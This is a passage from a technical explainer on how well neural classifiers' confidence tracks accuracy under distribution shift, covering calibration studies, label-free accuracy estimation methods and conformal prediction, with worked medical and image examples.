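| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
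| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling was better than no correction on both image datasets, but it worked less well on damaged images than on clean ones. Its ECE was at most 2.2% in the best-calibrated quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions and at least eight times that in the worst quarter. A single temperature can't correct overconfidence that varies with the damage, just as no single temperature suits all of the hospital's possible scanners.

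On a third dataset, temperature scaling made calibration worse. The dataset contains 37 million records of online advertisements, and the task is to predict whether someone clicks. Ovadia and colleagues replaced categories in the records, such as codes for the type of device or page, with random new ones. Median ECE was 9.7% for the ordinary network and 11.3% after temperature scaling. The ensemble, at 10.0%, was not the best calibrated here either, as dropout had a median ECE of 8.5%.

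Lower accuracy on familiar data need not mean worse self-assessment on new data. In an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues on handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the normal test set, but when they rotated or shifted the digits far enough, it had the best Brier score and was much less often confidently wrong. The result did not extend to larger tasks. The researchers found variational inference hard to get working on ImageNet, and the version limited to the last layer was no better than the ordinary network.

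### Does an ensemble add more than accuracy?

An ensemble seems to offer a separate warning, because networks with different starting points may disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that one network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while another gives the reverse. Each is confident, but their average is 0.5 for both. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the uncertainty that comes from disagreement from the uncertainty the members already had. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, so that

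$$\text{ensemble uncertainty} = \text{disagreement} + \text{average uncertainty of the members}$$

In the example, each network's uncertainty is 0.18 and the average prediction's uncertainty is 0.5, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.32. If disagreement is an independent sign of unfamiliar data, it should be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones when the individual networks are equally uncertain about both.

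Abe and colleagues tested 13 ensembles and found no such difference. The networks did disagree more on the new photographs, but only because they were individually more uncertain about them. Among photographs with the same average individual uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and new ones.

They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network of similar accuracy. On the images where the ensemble improved most over a single small network, the larger network tended to improve too. More generally, an ensemble's accuracy and calibration on new data followed from its performance on familiar data in the same way as a single network's.

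This appears to conflict with a control experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or severe damage. But Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar data, and a network with twice as many filters may be less accurate than an ensemble of ten. Both groups agree that an ensemble is better than its members. An ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much computation to run as one network, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five members give most of the benefit.

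### Newer designs

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers to see whether those that perform better on familiar data are also better calibrated when the data change. They used clean and damaged ImageNet photographs, a newly collected test set, artistic renditions of the same objects, and photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them.

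Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another non-convolutional design, were among the best calibrated on clean images, and they lost calibration more slowly than older designs as the damage increased. In these families, ECE rose much less than the error rate. On clean images, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones in most families. This trend reversed in most families as the damage increased. On the new test sets, the more accurate networks also tended to be better calibrated.

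Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on clean data usually does not carry over to changed data, while Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated designs on clean data stayed among the best on changed data. The findings differ because the first study compared methods such as temperature scaling, and the second compared network designs. Temperature scaling can greatly improve a network's calibration on clean images without changing how the network responds to blurred ones, whereas a different design can change both.

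Model size and the amount of training data did not explain the differences between designs. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their expected calibration error on ImageNet was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Minderer and colleagues suspect the design itself matters but did not isolate which part.

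The way ECE is measured can create part of any link between accuracy and ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.5. By chance, its measured accuracy will differ from 50% by about 4 percentage points on average. At a confidence of 0.95, the average difference is less than 2 points. A network whose accuracy falls from 95% to 50% on damaged images can therefore appear to lose calibration even if it doesn't. Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins could reverse the relation between accuracy and ECE within one family. But they ranked the designs similarly when they used the Brier score and log-likelihood, which need no bins. The bias from chance differences is also far too small to explain an ECE of 28.8%.

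All of these networks date from 2021 or earlier, and they classify images into a fixed list of labels. The results show that neural networks need not be overconfident on damaged images, but they don't cover today's much larger models.

### New patients

When a model moves to a new hospital, its inputs may be intact but come from different people. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether a model's uncertainty rises for such patients. Using two American databases with about 59,000 intensive-care stays in total, they trained models to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in hospital. They left groups such as elective admissions or patients with epilepsy out of the training data, then compared the models' uncertainty about those groups with their uncertainty about other patients.

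Almost every method failed to tell the new groups from familiar patients, except for newborns, whose measurements differed most from those of the adults in the training data. The methods included temperature scaling, dropout and several kinds of ensemble. A group can be new in a way that matters to doctors even when each member resembles some patient in the training data.

The test checks whether confidence can identify unfamiliar patients, not errors. If a model is as accurate for people with epilepsy as for everyone else, its confidence should not be lower for them. The result is a reason not to rely on confidence to detect a new population, but it does not show that the models were overconfident in their predictions for that population.

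In another test, Ulmer and colleagues picked one measurement at random, multiplied its value for every patient by a factor between 10 and 10,000, and repeated this 100 times. A misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit could have a similar effect in a real record. Most models became more confident, so using their uncertainty to identify the corrupted records worked much worse than guessing. The theorem of Hein and colleagues matters in practice here because a number in a medical record, unlike a pixel value, has no fixed maximum.

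Four methods did not follow this trend. Two of them only measure how unusual a record is and do not predict deaths. Of the two that do, one is an ensemble in which training keeps each member close to its own random starting values, and it was slightly less accurate than most of the other predictors. The other, a form of variational inference, was far less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63 for predicting death, compared with about 0.85 for an ordinary network. A model that predicts deaths poorly can therefore be better than an accurate one at noticing a corrupted record.

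A new population may also have the same kinds of patient in different proportions, which researchers call label shift when the proportions of the right answers change. Suppose the original tumour model moves from a specialist clinic, where half of the scans show a tumour, to a screening programme, where a tenth do. Tumour scans and healthy scans each look the same as before. The model's accuracy is still 84%, its average confidence is still 0.84, and its ECE is still zero. But only 37% of its "tumour" answers are now right, compared with 98% of its "healthy" answers. When it answers "tumour" with a confidence of 0.88, the true chance is 45%:

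$$\frac{0.88}{0.12} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.82, \qquad \frac{0.82}{1 + 0.82} \approx 0.45$$

The errors in the "tumour" and "healthy" answers cancel out, so only someone who checks calibration separately for each answer would find the problem. If the programme's staff know how common tumours are among their patients, they can correct the probabilities with the same calculation, without labelled scans.

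Weather forecasting gives some evidence from outside medicine. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) examined models that predict a temperature and the likely size of their own error, using a dataset built to include real changes in weather data. Miscalibration, measured as the average gap between predicted and actual error as a fraction of the predicted error, was 3.55 for a single model and 1.08 for an ensemble of ten. A prediction that overestimates the error can score at most 1 before averaging, so the single model's errors must often have been several times larger than it predicted. However, the paper gives only one figure for each model, with no separate figure for unshifted data, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence was due to the change in the weather.

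### Inputs with no correct label

A classifier must choose one of its labels even for an object outside all its categories. Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network on several collections of such images. They then trained a second network in which half of the training images were noise, altered slightly to raise confidence as much as possible, and rewarded it for giving every label the same probability on these:

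| Test images | Ordinary training | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The ordinary network is less confident on every unfamiliar collection, consistent with the drift that Kang and colleagues describe, but its confidence remains far above 0.1. This drop is only a partial warning that the data have changed, because a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs also accepts 72% of those from CIFAR-100 and 78% of the house numbers.

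Training on noise solved the problem for noise and greatly reduced it for house numbers, without making the network less accurate on CIFAR-10. It did not help with CIFAR-100 or classrooms, probably because these photographs look more like the training images than like noise. The new objects that are hardest to detect are therefore also the ones that could most plausibly appear when a classifier is in use.

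Ovadia and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They trained a classifier on ten topics from online newsgroups and tested it on messages about ten other topics and on unrelated sentences from another source. Most methods' predictions were most uncertain on the unrelated sentences. Only the ensemble's predictions were consistently more uncertain on the new topics than on the old ones.

In their hardest test, classifiers learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from genetic sequences, with an accuracy of about 80%, and then received a mixture that also included sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the ensemble, which did best, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. If the confidence had been accurate, at least 90% would have been. Any answer about a sequence from the other 60 classes had to be wrong, so the 65% figure depends partly on how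 many of those sequences the mixture contained.

### Familiar inputs with new answers

Confidence can give no warning at all when the right answers change and the inputs do not. A trained classifier's confidence $c(x)$ depends only on the input $x$, so its average is

$$E[c(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x)$$

A model's confidence is computed without the right answer. If the distribution of inputs $x$ stays the same but the right answers change, average confidence stays exactly the same, even if accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. The same is true of an ensemble's disagreement or any other score computed from the input alone.

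Suppose a model learns to label blood pressure as "high" or "normal" when doctors draw the line at 140, and the doctors later lower the line to 130. The model now wrongly labels every patient between the two values "normal". Its confidence in that label rises as the reading falls, so among these patients it is most confident about those at 131. It has almost the same confidence about a patient at 129, for whom "normal" is still right, so no threshold on confidence can separate the two patients. But the doctors know they changed the rule, so they can correct the old labels and retrain the model.

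A change in the relation between inputs and answers is harder to notice when nobody made it deliberately. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, list spurious correlation as one of three main causes of distribution shift. In this kind of shift, the training data contain a non-causal link that changes when the model is in use. For example, a hospital might use a portable X-ray machine only for its sickest patients, so a network trained on its images learns to treat the machine's marks as a sign of serious illness. At another hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone, each image would still look like one from the training data. The network would confidently report serious illness in healthy people, and staff would need to compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses to discover the errors.

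## Can accuracy on new data be estimated without labels?

Confirmed diagnoses are slow and expensive to collect, but a hospital gets new X-rays every day. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a model's accuracy on new data using only the inputs and the model's answers.

### One set of data, two accuracies

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method can estimate accuracy without labels for every kind of change in the data. To see why, suppose an input $x$ and its label $y$ are each 0 or 1, and the model answers with $x$. In the training data the two labels are equally common, and $x$ is 1 in 90% of cases with $y=1$ and in 30% of cases with $y=0$, so the model is right 80% of the time. In the new data, $x$ is 1 in 84% of cases, up from 60%.

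If the change is a covariate shift, 75% of cases with $x=1$ still have the label 1, and 87.5% of cases with $x=0$ still have the label 0, as in the training data. The accuracy in use is then

$$0.84 \times 0.75 + 0.16 \times 0.875 = 0.77$$

The change could also be a label shift, in which only the proportions of the labels change. If $\pi$ is the new share of cases with $y=1$, then $0.9\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.84$, so $\pi$ is 0.9 and the accuracy is

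$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.88$$

The unlabelled data are identical whether accuracy has fallen by 3 points or risen by 8, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases, and collecting more of them doesn't help. A model that had learned calibrated confidences in training would assign each answer a confidence of 0.75 or 0.875, and these would average 0.77 in use. Anyone who uses that average as the accuracy is assuming covariate shift, perhaps without noticing.

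The general result is that we can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if our assumptions, together with the data, leave one possible set of probabilities for the labels given each input. If they leave two, $q_1$ and $q_2$, then a classifier $f$ has two possible accuracies, which differ by

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\bigl[q_1(f(x) \mid x) - q_2(f(x) \mid x)\bigr]$$

We can choose an $f$ whose answer is more probable under $q_1$ than under $q_2$ wherever they differ. No term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so the two accuracies differ. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data.

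### What a weaker assumption can settle

A user often doesn't know which kind of shift has occurred, and both kinds may occur together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes an assumption, called sparse joint shift, that covers label shift and many covariate shifts. The labels and a few input features may change together in any way, but the remaining features must keep the same distribution given the label and the features that changed. In the paper's example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Over two years, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, leavers and stayers each look the same as before.

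In the example above, a second feature $z$ would help show which shift had occurred. Suppose that $z$ is 1 in 80% of cases with $y=1$ and in 20% of cases with $y=0$, whatever $x$ is. Among the new cases with $x=1$, the share with $z=1$ would be 65% under the covariate shift and 78% under the label shift. The user can observe that share without labels.

This works only if the remaining features differ enough between labels, and Chen and colleagues show that it can't work in general if more than half of the features may shift. On real datasets with natural shifts, their method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. It is better suited to tables of customer records, whose columns have separate meanings, than to photographs, where a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel.

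### Counting the confident answers

For images and text, Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which needs only a trained classifier and some labelled examples of the familiar data. Suppose the classifier gets 800 of 1,000 familiar examples right. The user sorts the examples by confidence and sets a threshold that exactly 800 of them exceed. She then runs the classifier on the new data and takes the share of answers above the same threshold as its accuracy. In symbols, with $s(x)$ for the confidence and $t$ for the threshold,

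$$P_{\text{familiar}}(s(x) < t) = \text{error}_{\text{familiar}}, \qquad \text{estimated error}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}(s(x) < t)$$

The 800 answers above the threshold need not be the 800 right ones, as long as there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. This must also hold on the new data. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, but they do have to vary. For the stock-market model that gives its right predictions 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 would correctly show accuracy falling from 40% to 10%, but no threshold works for the model that gives every prediction 0.95.

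The balance can easily fail. The tumour model from the previous section has an accuracy of 84% on its original scanner, and 84% of its readings are more than 0.33 away from zero. Applying that threshold to the three replacement scanners gives these estimates:

| Scanner | True accuracy | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fainter | 69% | 69% | 56% |
| Lower contrast | 69% | 80% | 77% |
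| Noisier | 69% | 88% | 88% |

Thresholded confidence is wrong for all three scanners, and for the noisier one it rises while accuracy falls.

Garg and colleagues describe a kind of shift for which the method does work. Suppose a model adds a reliable feature and a shortcut, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. In "yes" cases, the reliable feature is spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the shortcut is usually 1 but is −1 when it misleads. When the shortcut is right, the total is at least 1, so the answer is correct. When it misleads, the total is spread evenly between −1 and 3, so a quarter of the answers are wrong and a quarter of the totals are within 0.5 of zero. "No" cases mirror this. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of totals closer to zero than the threshold therefore equals the true error rate, however often the shortcut misleads.

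The threshold stops working if the reliable feature becomes weaker. If that feature reaches only 1.2 and the shortcut is misleading in 80% of cases, the model's accuracy is 33%, but the method estimates 53%.

### Tests, and their worth in labels

To judge such estimates, we can ask how many labels would do as well. If someone labels $n$ randomly chosen new examples, the measured accuracy misses the true accuracy $a$ by an average of about

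$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} \;\le\; \frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}$$

An estimation method with an average error of $e$ is therefore no more accurate than an estimate from about $0.16/e^2$ labels. Garg and colleagues compared several methods after temperature scaling on familiar data, and the table shows some of the methods' average errors in percentage points. The fourth column shows a method that counts how often two networks disagree.

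| New data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Disagreement | Labels worth as much as thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 2,500 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 | 17.9 | 630 |
| Handwritten digits, other collections | 14.8 | 3.5 | 24.4 | 130 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 110 |
| Entity-13, new subgroups | 21.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 36 |
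| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 | 23.5 | 12 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 | 29.6 | 5 |

The last three rows group ImageNet's categories into broader ones. The new data includes kinds of object that were not in the training data, such as new breeds in a category of dogs. Thresholded confidence is still the best of the three methods there, but measuring accuracy on 40 labeled images would give a better estimate.

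Labelled data from other shifts can improve an accuracy estimate, but a method that doesn't use them can still do better. Garg and colleagues tested a method that estimates accuracy on new data by subtracting the drop in average confidence from the accuracy on familiar data. They then corrected it using labelled examples of damaged and newly collected images of familiar subgroups. On new subgroups in Living-17, the correction reduced the method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. Thresholded confidence, which used none of those labels, had an error of 10.2 points.

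The label count also makes these methods look better than they are, because an estimate from a random labeled sample is about as likely to be too low as too high. In contrast, when Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) tested four earlier methods on 11 image datasets in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, the methods usually overestimated accuracy. For networks trained in ordinary ways, thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8 points. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell.

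### Two networks that disagree

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same images, changing only its random starting point or the order of the images. On new images of the same kind, the two copies disagreed about as often as each was wrong. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the average error rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement rate was 30.7%. The similarity is surprising because two networks with that error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if they made the same mistakes, to 67%, if they never erred on the same image.

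The explanation they give is calibration. Imagine training a great many copies and picking out the images that 80% of them call "cat" and 20% call "dog". If these proportions are calibrated, 80% of the images really are cats. Two randomly chosen copies disagree with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

A randomly chosen copy is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, which gives the same sum. The two rates therefore match at every level of agreement, so they also match overall.

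Now suppose the data change and only half of those images are cats. The copies still disagree on 32% of them, but the error rate is 50%. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular for this reason. They show that the disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the copies' combined probabilities, so it is another self-estimate. To know whether to trust it on new data, a user must check calibration on that data, which requires the same labels needed to measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption on familiar data.

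Kirsch and Gal also tested the assumption on 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse still on a second dataset with the same categories. However, the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement. The calibration measures do not explain this, and there may be a regularity that nobody has accounted for.

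Jiang and colleagues found that the disagreement rate roughly followed the error rate even when they trained networks on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and error rates reached 50% to 60%. The estimate was less reliable when the test data differed from the training data. They trained networks on one of four image types (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the other three. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions included training on photographs and testing on sketches.

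A network trained on too little data makes errors that depend on chance details of its training, so a second copy trained separately often answers differently. But two copies that have learned to treat a portable X-ray machine as a sign of illness will agree on the same wrong answer.

### Agreement on the line

Using many networks can partly correct for this. Earlier work had found that if one plots networks' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Without labels nobody can draw that line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered that the rates at which pairs of networks agree often lie on nearly the same line, and agreement needs no labels. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the normal distribution function, which straightens the line, the relation is

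$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate on new data}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate on familiar data}) + b$$

The user measures how often each pair of networks agrees on familiar data and on new data, fits $a$ and $b$ to those rates, and then puts a network's accuracy on familiar data into the formula. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement rates give $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$, so a network that is 90% accurate on clear photographs should be 81% accurate on foggy ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

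Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks this way, using a refined version that also uses each network's own agreement with the others. The average error was 1.3 points on satellite images and 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of CIFAR-10 photographs on which the two lines have slightly different slopes. Thresholded confidence had similar errors overall but was generally inaccurate for the weaker networks. The agreement method worked equally well for weak and strong networks, because the estimate for a weak network also uses information from all the others. A developer with only one network can use copies saved at different stages of its training, though the errors are somewhat larger.

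The method also gives users a way to spot unreliable estimates without labels. On tissue images from different hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras, the models' accuracies did not lie on a line, and neither did their agreement rates, which can be measured without labels. The method's average errors were 5.5 and 5.0 points, about the same as from estimating accuracy with 50 to 65 labeled examples. Thresholded confidence had errors of about 12 points on both datasets and gave no comparable warning.

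But a close fit to a line doesn't prove that the estimate is right. When doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure, the correct labels change but the networks' predictions don't, so every pair of networks agrees exactly as often as before. The points therefore lie on a perfect line with $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the method estimates no loss of accuracy. The method also relies on the two lines matching, which Baek and colleagues observed in neural networks but had no theory to explain. Other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, did not show this pattern.

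### Three independent clues

Accuracy can provably be estimated from the agreement between sources of evidence if their errors are independent. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) assume that an input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the correct label. The new data may otherwise differ from the training data in any way.

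In a simple version, two labels are equally common and each view $i$ yields a guess that is right with probability $a_i$, whichever label is correct. Let $e_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If the errors are independent, the rate at which two views agree satisfies

$$2 \times \text{agreement}_{ij} - 1 = e_i e_j$$

Three pairs give three equations for three unknowns. Write $c_{ij}$ for the left-hand side. Then

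$$e_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Suppose views 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, views 1 and 3 on 66%, and views 2 and 3 on 62%. The formula gives $e_1 = 0.8$, so view 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for view 2 and 70% for view 3. This idea goes back to work by Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, and Steinhardt and Liang extend it to many labels and to losses that depend on probabilities.

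The square root could also be negative, in which case the first view would be right only 10% of the time. Unlabelled data can't rule this out, because swapping the meanings of the two labels would leave the data unchanged. Steinhardt and Liang therefore estimate the lowest loss possible under any relabelling. This equals the true loss only if the model fits the correct labels better than any rearrangement of them.

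The formula is also unreliable for weak models. If all three views are right 55% of the time, each pair agrees on 50.5% of inputs, and 10,000 unlabelled examples are too few to reliably distinguish that from the 50% expected from guessing. A hundred labels would be enough to estimate each view's accuracy to within about 5 points.

Independent views are hard to get in practice. If views 2 and 3 share some mistakes and agree on 75% of inputs instead of 62%, the formula's estimate of the second view's accuracy rises from 80% to 93%, and its estimate of the first's falls from 90% to 78%. Two copies of a network trained on the same images are poor candidates because they are likely to share many mistakes. Steinhardt and Liang's method can allow for some shared mistakes. For example, if people write the digit 4 in two different ways, the method can require independence only within each way of writing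 it.

### A critic that looks for trouble

Rosenfeld and Garg aim for a cautious upper limit on the error rather than a best guess. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the critic succeeds, the new data could plausibly be labelled in a way that means the first classifier does badly. If the critic can't disagree much despite being trained to, that is some evidence that the first classifier is still accurate.

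The reasoning starts from the fact that a classifier's error is its disagreement with the true labels. Its error on new data therefore equals its error on familiar data plus the extra disagreement with the true labels that the new data bring. The true labels are unknown, but nobody chose them to make the classifier look bad, whereas the critic had exactly that aim. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's extra disagreement is at least as large, and conclude that

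$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{familiar}} + \text{critic's extra disagreement} + \text{sampling allowance}$$

Suppose a classifier has an 8% error rate on familiar data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar examples and 30% of new ones, a difference of 27 points. With 5,000 examples of each kind, a 99% guarantee requires an allowance of about 5 points. The error rate on new data should therefore be at most 8 + 27 + 5 = 40%.

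The table shows the results for networks trained in ordinary ways. An estimate counts as safe if it does not overstate accuracy.

| Method | Average error in points | Safe estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic using raw scores, no sampling allowance | 8.3 | 76% |
| Critic using raw scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic using all internal features | 28.1 | 100% |

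The critic's limits remained valid even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70 points, so this method does not start to overestimate accuracy for the weakest models. However, it often makes a good model look much worse than it is.

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted a failure with training methods that push a network to represent familiar and new data indistinguishably. It is then hard for a critic that uses those representations to disagree with the classifier on new data but not on familiar data, even if the classifier is wrong. With such networks, only 75% of the limits based on raw scores were valid. The assumption about the critic also can't be checked without labels, because it is equivalent to the limit itself, apart from sampling error.

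Labelling a random sample of the new data gives the same kind of limit without that assumption. With 100 labelled examples, there is a 99% probability that the true error is at most 15 percentage points above the error measured on the sample, for any model and any change in the data.

### When a few labels are enough

Labels are especially valuable when only a few explanations are possible. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) distinguishes cases where learning a classifier for new data requires labels from cases where it doesn't. In one example, either of two features separates the labels perfectly in training, but the two features predict different labels on new data. If the new data resemble the training data on only one feature, unlabelled data are enough to choose that feature. If they resemble it on both, no amount of unlabelled data will help, but a few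 labels will.

The same is true of the example with two accuracies. Someone who knows that the accuracy is either 77% or 88% could label 100 cases, choose the figure closer to the accuracy on those cases, and be right at least nine times in ten.

A hospital that replaces scanners, changes its procedures or admits different patients would have to label a new sample each time. A label-free estimate takes very little computation to update every day, so staff can use a sudden drop in it to decide when to collect new labels. They would still need to label some cases at regular intervals to catch changes like the new blood-pressure threshold.

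## What can be guaranteed however weak the model is?

A hospital that labels some of its own cases can use those labels both to measure the model's accuracy and to support a guarantee about its answers. The guarantee holds even if the model is very poor, but a poor model's answers will be vaguer.

### Listing labels until the true one is probably there

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of candidate answers. Conformal coverage is how often the set contains the true answer, whereas a selective classifier's coverage is the share of inputs it answers.

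Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction. They use it to put a range around a predicted number, but it works in the same way for labels:

1. Split the labelled examples into two parts and train the model on one of them.
2. For each of the $n$ examples in the other part, compute a score that is high when the model gives the true label little probability, such as 1 minus that probability.
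3. Choose a target $1-\alpha$, such as 90%, and sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and list the labels whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The new input's true label also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. Suppose the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally probable. The unknown score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, and in those cases the set contains the true label. In general, if no two scores are equal,

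$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{true label in set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so a model that had learned nothing would have the same conformal coverage, provided its developers didn't train it on the 99 examples. With eight examples or fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, so the procedure has to list every label.

The 90% is an average over possible samples of 99 examples as well as over new inputs, so the threshold from a particular sample might give 87% or 93%.

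### What a weak model costs

The classifier with ten equally common labels recognises 20% of its inputs and guesses the rest, so it is right only 28% of the time, though its AUROC is 0.86. It gives the true label of a recognised input a probability of 1, and so a score of 0. For every other input, it gives each label a probability of 0.1, and so a score of 0.9.

To reach 90% overall, the sets must contain the true label for all of the recognised inputs and for 70 of every 80 others, or 87.5%. Since the ten labels of an unrecognised input have equal scores, the procedure has to break ties at random, for example by adding a tiny random number to each score. It then lists each of these labels with a probability of 87.5%, which makes 8.75 labels on average. Over all inputs, the average set has

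$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 8.75 = 7.2 \text{ labels}$$

No procedure could reach 90% coverage with fewer labels from this model, because each label in the set for an unrecognised input has only a 10% chance of being correct. Without random tie-breaking, those sets would contain all ten labels, the average set size would be 8.2, and conformal coverage would be 100%.

Worse confidence makes the sets larger even if the answers stay the same. The table compares three versions of the classifier, all with an accuracy of 28% and a conformal coverage of 90%:

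| Confidence | Average labels per set |
|---|---|
| 1 for recognised inputs, 0.1 for guesses | 7.2 |
| 1 for recognised inputs and half of the guesses, 0.1 for the other guesses | 8.5 |
| 0.28 for every answer | 8.75 |

A model with no information about any input would need 9 labels.

In the first version, a set with a single label is always right, so set size is a useful warning. The second version has false recognitions, and its sets average 7.5 labels whether the recognition is real or false. They contain the true label every time for real recognitions but only 75% of the time for false ones. Conformal prediction limits how often the sets miss the true label, but it doesn't detect which sets have missed it.

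### Ninety per cent on average

Barber and colleagues use the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges should be right 95% of the time, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as such patients are rare and the ranges for older patients are right more than 95% of the time.

Patients would prefer a range with a 95% chance of containing the outcome for someone with exactly their own characteristics. Earlier researchers had proved that, if the characteristics vary continuously, any method that guarantees this for every possible distribution of data must give ranges of infinite average length, which makes it useless. The labelled data almost certainly contain no patient with exactly the same values, and without further assumptions the outcome at those values could be very different from the outcomes at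 similar values. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews later work that proved similar limits for estimating the average or median outcome at a given input.

A weaker guarantee would be that the ranges are right 95% of the time within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% overall. Even if all the failures fall in one such subgroup, they affect at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of its members. But ranges that are right 99.5% of the time can be extremely wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better than this one.

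The promise becomes practical if the doctor chooses subgroups, such as men under 25, in advance and calculates a separate threshold for each. Barber and colleagues also consider larger collections of subgroups, such as every group of patients within some distance of a given point. For these, useful ranges are possible when there are few characteristics compared with labelled patients. When there are more than twice as many characteristics as patients, as can easily happen if the characteristics are the pixels of a photograph, the crude method is again about the best available, under a slightly stricter definition of coverage.

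### Reweighting old examples for new data

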